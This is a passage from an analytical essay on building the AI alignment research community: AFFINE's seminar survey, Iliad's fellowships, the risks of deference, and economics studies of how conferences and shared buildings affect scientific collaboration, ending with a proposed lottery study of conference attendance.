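### The survey a month later

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effects on their productivity and mental state at 8 and 8.1. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar, and would consider asking more than ten for a small favor such as reviewing a post. AFFINE played down these numbers on principle but also called them "really good".

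The figure for contacts is the most useful because it measures what people did rather than how they felt. If all the contacts were fellow participants, each person had kept up with a quarter of the other 29, which would be valuable to someone who had no colleagues before. But the published results don't include how many participants already knew each other or what counted as contact, which could be anything from a message in a group chat to a weekly call about a shared problem. A month is also too short to tell whether the contacts will last, and any "long-term" effect that participants reported was a prediction.

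All the answers are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. People willing to spend a month on alignment theory might have learned a lot and met collaborators anyway. When more people applied than the château could take, AFFINE opened an online version for the same dates, but its retrospective has no results for that group. Such results would have been hard to interpret anyway, since the organizers presumably gave the château places to the applicants they thought strongest. They could learn more next time by drawing lots among borderline applicants and asking everyone a year later what they were working on and why.

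MIRI's experience is a reason not to rely on ratings. Guests at its 2013 workshops also rated them highly, but less independent work followed than Muehlhauser had hoped.

Participants who worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to, told AFFINE that the seminar had been much more useful than the governance events they had attended. The organizers had at first seen their presence as a flaw in a theory seminar, but now plan to invite more people like them.

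AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. The team plans to start with the hard problems, leave more time unscheduled and give each participant a regular mentor. It also intends to study MIRI's old workshops and would eventually like to build a permanent hub.

### How Iliad became a standing organization

Benson-Tilsen had urged donors to fund the fellowship year as well as the seminar. He thought learning to approach alignment probably takes several years, and much of what people gained in a month could go to waste without longer support. A month after the seminar, AFFINE was still hoping to start a longer fellowship, while Iliad, which had begun with conferences, was already running one.

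Iliad, a nonprofit that organized the ILIAD conferences and other events, took applications in late 2025 for a six-week residency with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into alignment (*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, 2025). Residents worked with mentors, mainly on developing a research proposal. In 2026, according to *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, Iliad split the residency into the Intensive, a month-long taught course, and the Fellowship, three months of mentored research meant to give fellows "adequate time to generate substantial research outputs".

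Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first Intensive, in London in April 2026. Students spent about six and a half hours a day on lectures, discussion and exercises, with a new subject each day. The August course in Berkeley had about 37 students. Iliad (2026) reports a tenfold rise in applicants per cohort between April and September, which implies roughly 400 for September. By then Iliad had 15 to 20 full-time staff and an internal research team. It was adding three more fellowship cohorts before the end of the year and hoped to incubate research groups like Timaeus and Simplex.

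Iliad's director of education acknowledges that this speed caused problems. Almost none of the first Intensive's modules existed more than two days before somebody had to teach them, and the summer fellows did not learn what they were supposed to deliver until later in the program. Students mostly liked the April course, but the teaching was uneven and some students questioned the choice of topics.

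The Intensive has a different purpose from AFFINE's seminar. It teaches established theories, with exercises and solutions, and Iliad wants the written materials to be good enough that students can learn from them even when the teaching is poor. This makes sense for singular learning theory, which has theorems to learn. Collins's study of laser builders suggests that written materials would work less well for research judgment, which students are more likely to learn from the Fellowship's mentors.

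Iliad says it added fellowships because there may be little time before very powerful AI arrives and because it had many good applicants. It still runs its conferences and has not described them as a failure. But the move from six weeks to three months suggests that the residency was too short for substantial research, and a five-day conference is much shorter. A conference also could not teach twenty subjects to someone who knew none of them.

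The conferences probably also made the new organization easier to build. About 15 people created the first curriculum, each writing about their own specialty. The director of education credits the network built by Gietelink Oldenziel, now Iliad's executive director. Many of the modules cover subjects familiar from ILIAD, including computational mechanics, debate and agent foundations. But the network was older than the conferences. Gietelink Oldenziel had been writing to academics such as Murfet before the 2023 summit, and had already helped turn that meeting into Timaeus.

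Iliad's growth is therefore stronger evidence that meetings can help start an institution than that they can work without one. The conferences suited people who already had a research subject and an income, while the newer programs are for people who still need to find both. These programs also need year-round funding for fellows and staff.

### Shared errors and deference

Collins's electrodes also show how personal contact can spread an error. Along with a real skill, a laboratory passed on an unnecessary demand for precision. Other groups could show it was unnecessary because their roughly made lasers worked. Alignment theorists have no such test, so a group that lives together for a month could all go home with the same mistaken idea of what matters.

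Deference to prominent people makes this more likely. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that the field invested too much in technical research and too little in persuading everyone not to build human-level AI. It attributes this to a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference", meaning that many people made the same mistake because they trusted the same few thinkers, especially Yudkowsky. It recommends that people say when they are deferring rather than stop deferring.

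Suppose five mentors recommend the same problem to a newcomer, and each independent recommendation should double the odds that the problem is worth working on. Five independent recommendations should multiply the odds by 32, but if four of the mentors are only repeating the fifth, the odds should only double. The newcomer can't tell which is the case unless the mentors explain where their opinions came from. *Dangers of deference* adds that people find it hard to plan with borrowed opinions or to revise them as evidence comes in, and recommends giving substantial weight to what one can see for oneself.

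AFFINE's admissions criteria may have increased the risk. The organizers wanted participants who would not disrupt the group and who would care about saving the world if they thought extinction was likely. Richard Ngo, who later became a mentor, objected in the comments on AFFINE's proposal that the first requirement might exclude some of the most interesting candidates, and that the second would select for motives that make people worse at open-ended research. plex replied that the aim was to keep out people who were reckless or too overconfident to be curious, while welcoming those who disagreed in order to find the truth. But nearly everyone had to take the danger seriously, plex insisted, because the atmosphere depended on it. A participant later praised the month among "smart people who share your mission", but being in such a group does not make it easier to notice if the mission is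 mistaken.

Peer teaching offers some protection, since no single mentor dominates, but it doesn't help against an error most of the group already shares. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that alignment researchers get no feedback from the minds they are trying to understand, and have to create their own feedback by looking for flaws in plausible ideas. He wanted AFFINE to give more weight to this habit when choosing participants. For future seminars, the organizers plan workshops on a method called builder-breaker, in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for ways it could fail.

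Publishing course materials is another safeguard, as Iliad found when it released those from the Intensive. One passage describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent has A, it will pay a little to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It ends up with A again, minus three payments. The passage concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, a single numerical scale for ranking every outcome.

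A commenter who had written a criticism of this argument was surprised to find it there with no mention of the dispute. The usual objection is that an agent may be unable to rank some options. Suppose it has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and a £100 raise for the Paris job would not change that. It might give up the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then give up Rome for Paris without the raise, and lose £100 for nothing. But it can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It can do this without ranking all its options on a single scale. No such scale could describe its preferences, because Rome would have to equal Paris both with and without the raise.

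Another commenter agreed that the point was true and important, but thought people find the original argument convincing because many real tasks, such as making a profit, do have a complete ranking of outcomes. The question remains contested, and one reader of *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay that attacks the argument, complained that it defined coherence theorems too narrowly. A different module of Iliad's course covers what happens when an agent's preferences violate the usual assumptions, so at least one of the roughly 20 contributors knew that those assumptions matter.

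Because Iliad had put the passage online, people who had never taken the course could object to it. At Hostačov, the conversations the organizers valued most took place at whiteboards that participants soon wiped clean, so only the people in the room could object to what was said.

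## What studies of other sciences found about meetings and shared buildings

AFFINE's survey had no comparison group, and nobody seems to have run a controlled study of meetings among alignment theorists. Economists have studied meetings in other fields. Their main difficulty is that people choose which meetings to attend. A researcher looking for collaborators is more likely to go to a conference, and might have found some without it. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where researchers did not choose whom they met.

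Such cases also help to separate two ways in which being in the same place can be useful. Suppose a specialist in causal diagrams and a specialist in computational mechanics could write a good paper together. They first have to discover that the other exists and knows something relevant, which economists call a search cost. Then they have to explain half-formed ideas, catch misunderstandings and find time for the project every week, which is an execution cost. A conference mainly lowers the search cost, while a shared building lowers both and keeps lowering the execution cost every working day.

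### How much a meeting helps people find partners

In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. About 4,200 people were on the program. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) checked how many of them went on to write papers with one another, and compared them with participants from the three previous years. To allow for other changes over the period, they used a similar conference in the Midwest that took place as usual. Their sample from the two conference series was 17,467 academics.

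Across all these conferences, 15.6 percent of participants later wrote a paper with someone else on the program, not counting people with whom they were already presenting. The cancellation lowered this share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. The drop was clear only for collaborations between people from different institutions. Collaborations within the same broad theme fell by about half, though the estimate is smaller and less certain for people who would definitely have attended. Speaking in the same session made no detectable difference.

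The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published in total. Some of them probably found other coauthors, so the conference may have changed who worked together more than how much work they did. It may also have matched coauthors better, since people from the cancelled meeting who published together did so in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. Two problems complicate the estimates by Campos and colleagues. The program included coauthors who had never planned to travel, which probably makes the effect look too small, and the storm also stopped the job interviews that usually took place alongside the talks.

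A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports one run with Harvard Medical School among applicants to a program offering up to $800,000 for medical imaging research. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of one another's ideas. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

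Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28 percent of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent of those in different rooms, an increase of 75 percent. That increase depends on roughly eight pairs, because only 19 same-room pairs applied together and about 11 would have been expected to anyway. Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4 to 112 percent for the increase, and their simplest comparison falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Reviewers did not score the same-room applications any higher, and the experimenters did not follow the pairs long enough to see what they published.

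The experiment also tested more than conversation, since every application needed at least two investigators and the winners received money. In that respect, the Harvard evenings were more like the UK AI Security Institute's combination of a conference and a grant fund than like ILIAD.

The Gordon Research Conferences are much closer to ILIAD in form. Scientists have to apply, and usually 80 to 150 spend a week living together at a remote site, with informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, compared 1,254 people who attended 15 of the biology conferences between 1992 and 1995 with about 2,000 similar researchers who did not. Attendees who had never written with anyone else at the conference had 9.4 percent more collaborations with other attendees afterwards. For those who already had collaborators there, the increase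 was 19.5 percent. Their total number of collaborations hardly changed.

These percentages depend heavily on the statistical method. For people without earlier ties, a simpler calculation put the increase at about tenfold. Chai and Freeman got 9.4 percent by predicting attendance from a researcher's experience, distance from the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. Their method assumes that these characteristics affect collaboration only by making people more or less likely to attend. But the same paper reports that, among attendees, junior researchers and those who lived nearby formed more collaborations. That makes the assumption doubtful, so the conference most similar to ILIAD provides some of the weakest causal evidence.

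Meetings can also spread ideas among people who never write together. de Leon and McQuillin, in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same hurricane to estimate that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Tham (2018), in *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, found that scientists who served together on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and that the effect grew with the number of times they had met. This gives some support to holding a yearly conference with many returning participants, although a citation may show only that one scientist remembers another.

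### What a shared building adds

The most informative study of shared buildings is Catalini (2017), *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, which examined laboratory moves at the Jussieu science campus in Paris. After France banned asbestos from public buildings, the public body removing it from the campus moved laboratories in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to be. The study used 39,527 publications to follow the effects up to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

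Becoming neighbors made two laboratories about 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together in a given year. Joint work was rare to begin with, at 0.4 percent of pairs a year, and the increase took at least two years to appear. Most of the increase came from laboratories that had previously worked on different topics and cited different papers, presumably because those with similar interests already knew about each other.

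The separated pairs help to show whether sharing a building mattered because it introduced people or because it made working together easier. If ease was the main reason, moving people apart should have reversed the gain. Catalini found no significant fall in collaboration, which suggests that the building had mattered mostly for introducing people. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real decline. One version of the calculation shows a slight increase and another a fall of more than a third. Separated pairs could also still meet for lunch, since laboratories on the campus were about 170 meters apart on average and no recorded distance exceeded 450 meters.

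Even so, separation seems to have affected the quality of joint work. Pairs that kept writing together after a move separated them produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter of their field, while new neighbors produced more. After five years or more, the literature that neighbors cited was about 20 percent more similar, even leaving out their joint papers, whereas the literature that separated laboratories cited became less similar. These results fit the idea that the effort of carrying out a collaboration affects its quality more than whether it happens. The moves were not random, but collaboration did not rise before laboratories became neighbors, so there is no sign that they arranged to be near people they already planned to work with.

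Theorists who leave a shared office usually end up far apart. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, analyzed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive ideas. A paper counts as disruptive here if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it drew on. Remote team members mostly worked together on technical tasks late in a project, and were less likely to come up with ideas or design the research together.

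This sample is much larger than the others, but the researchers chose whether to work at a distance. A remote team may form because a nearly finished project needs a specialist, and such a project was unlikely to overturn a field anyway. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, a team's chance of a breakthrough falls by around 2 percentage points when it splits up across locations. The column also says this relationship is expected to change over time, so an average over past decades may overstate the disadvantage of working remotely now.

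### Counting pairs and working days

A conference gives many more pairs of people a chance to talk than a small institute does, but for much less time. A five-day meeting of 120 people, about the size of the first ILIAD, contains 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 possible pairs and takes up 600 person-days. An institute of ten people has only 45 pairs, but at 230 working days each, they spend 2,300 person-days there a year.

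The last column of the table shows how long each person could spend with each of the others if they talked one-on-one for eight hours a day and divided the time equally.

| Setting | Possible pairs | Person-days | Time with each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of 120, five days | 7,140 | 600 | 20 minutes |
| Meeting of 35, five days | 595 | 175 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Seminar of 30, one month at six days a week | 435 | 780 | 7 hours |
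| Institute of ten, one year | 45 | 2,300 | 204 hours |

The conference has about 160 times as many pairs as the institute, but each pair at the institute has about 600 times as much time together. Twenty minutes is enough to learn that somebody is working on a related problem, but seldom enough to agree on a definition. Nobody at an institute talks for eight hours a day, but even one hour a day would come to about 26 hours a year with each colleague.

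The rate of collaboration per pair varies too much between these studies to predict how many collaborations another meeting would produce. The hurricane prevented about 76 collaborations among 8.8 million pairs of political scientists. At that rate, a meeting of 120 people would produce 0.06 collaborations. The Harvard sessions raised each pair's chance of a joint application by 0.12 percentage points, which would mean eight or nine more joint applications from the same meeting. The second rate is about 140 times the first, partly because people at a conference of 4,200 never speak to most of the others, and partly because the Harvard participants had a grant to apply for.

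The calculation also assumes that all pairs are strangers and equally likely to work well together. Many people at ILIAD had met before, and many others had little to say to each other. An institute's leaders can choose ten people they expect to work well together, but if they choose badly, those people are stuck with one another for much longer than a week. After a conference, a pair can continue online, and a 20-minute conversation may lead to months of correspondence. The table leaves out those months, when most of the work may get done.

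### What probably applies to alignment theorists

Political scientists and medical researchers have thousands of colleagues they have never heard of. Agent foundations is so small that most established researchers already know of each other and can read each other's posts within hours, so a meeting can't do much to help them find one another. The findings about new partners should apply better to newcomers and to academics from neighboring fields, such as the complexity theorists whom Irving hoped to interest in alignment.

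The studies disagree about how similar the fields of two potential partners should be. The gains at Jussieu came mostly from laboratories with little in common. At Harvard, 11 of the 19 same-room pairs that applied together worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms, and the effect of the cancelled conference was largest within themes. One plausible explanation is that neighbors have years to learn each other's vocabulary, while people who meet for 90 minutes need to share most of it already. The participants in the April 2024 boundaries workshop, who each translated the same talk into a different branch of mathematics, would probably have benefited from more time to do this. If this explanation is right, a short meeting that mixes many subjects will produce fewer partnerships than the variety of its participants would suggest.

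For researchers who already know each other, as Demski and Garrabrant did when they talked at Carnegie Mellon, the most relevant estimate is the 19.5 percent increase among existing collaborators at the Gordon conferences. Self-selection is hardest to rule out for this group, because people who already have a project together may attend a conference to work on it.

MIRI's former theorists knew each other well when they left in 2024, and the evidence from Jussieu gives some reason to expect their collaborations to survive. But unlike the Paris laboratories, they also lost their common employer. The research on remote teams suggests that they would have the most trouble forming ideas together, which is a large part of the work in agent foundations. Theorists may be better at this than the average remote team, because they need no shared equipment and many are used to working out concepts in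 writing. Still, this finding about remote teams seems the most worrying one for a scattered field, even though the evidence for causation is weaker than in the Harvard result.

Researchers who work near each other tend to become more alike, but this may not hold in theoretical alignment. Demski's thinking and that of his colleagues tended to diverge over a decade that included his years at MIRI. Laboratories with established methods can borrow each other's techniques, but in a field without agreed methods, people who talk every day may just become clearer about why they disagree.

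Differences in funding also limit the comparison. Most of the political scientists presumably had university posts or were studying for degrees, so a new partnership mainly took time. Two independent theorists who meet at Lighthaven may have no salary while they work on a joint project. In that case, estimates from universities will be too optimistic unless a funder pays them.

These economists counted papers, citations and grant applications, but none measured whether newcomers learned to recognize a promising problem. Their findings are therefore mostly about joint work, with a little about shared problems and almost nothing about research judgment. The evidence on research judgment is still mostly qualitative, like Collins's interviews with laser builders. Journal rankings would also be a poor measure of success for theorists who publish much of their work on a forum.

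### A study that organizers could run

Chai and Freeman planned to compare accepted applicants who attended with accepted applicants who stayed at home, but could not get the data. They also thought it would help to know whom the conferences had turned away. ILIAD had many more applicants than places in 2024, so its organizers may already have suitable records. They could compare the amount of later joint work by applicants they narrowly accepted and those they narrowly rejected. This would take little effort. However, ILIAD's selection criteria are unclear, and if the organizers favored borderline applicants who already had friends at the conference, attendance would look more useful than it was.

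A lottery would solve that problem at future meetings:

1. The organizers admit the 80 strongest applicants outright and choose another 80 whom they would be equally happy to have.
2. Before the draw, everyone in the second group lists the people in the field with whom they already work or regularly talk.
3. The organizers draw lots for the remaining 40 places.
4. Two years later, somebody counts the papers, substantial posts and grant applications that each person in the lottery has written with any of the 80 who were admitted outright.

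Counting only work with those 80 gives winners and losers the same set of potential partners. The two-year wait is necessary because joint papers at Jussieu took at least that long to appear. The analysis should keep winners who didn't come and losers who got to know some of the 80 elsewhere, since leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

A lottery for conference places could reveal a large effect on collaboration but could not rule out a modest one. Suppose that 15 percent of the losers would write something with one of the 80 anyway. With 40 people in each group, a study of a single conference would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if attendance raised this to about 42 percent. Combining three years of lotteries could detect a rise to 30 percent. The hurricane study implies that attending a conference makes collaboration about 18 percent more likely, which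 would mean a rise from 15 to just under 18 percent. Detecting that would take about 2,900 people in each group, far more than the field has.

Organizers could also randomize within a meeting without turning anyone away. If they divided 120 participants into 20 random discussion groups of six and formed new groups every day, they would create up to 1,500 random pairs in five days to compare with the remaining 5,600 or so. This would show whether small-group conversation leads to joint work among people who attend, but not what they would have done had they stayed home.

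To learn about research judgment, the organizers could ask everyone in the lottery, at the start and after two years, to explain why their current problem is worth working on. Experienced researchers would rate the answers without knowing who had attended. The raters would often disagree, so it would be best to have several rate each answer and to publish their individual ratings along with the average.
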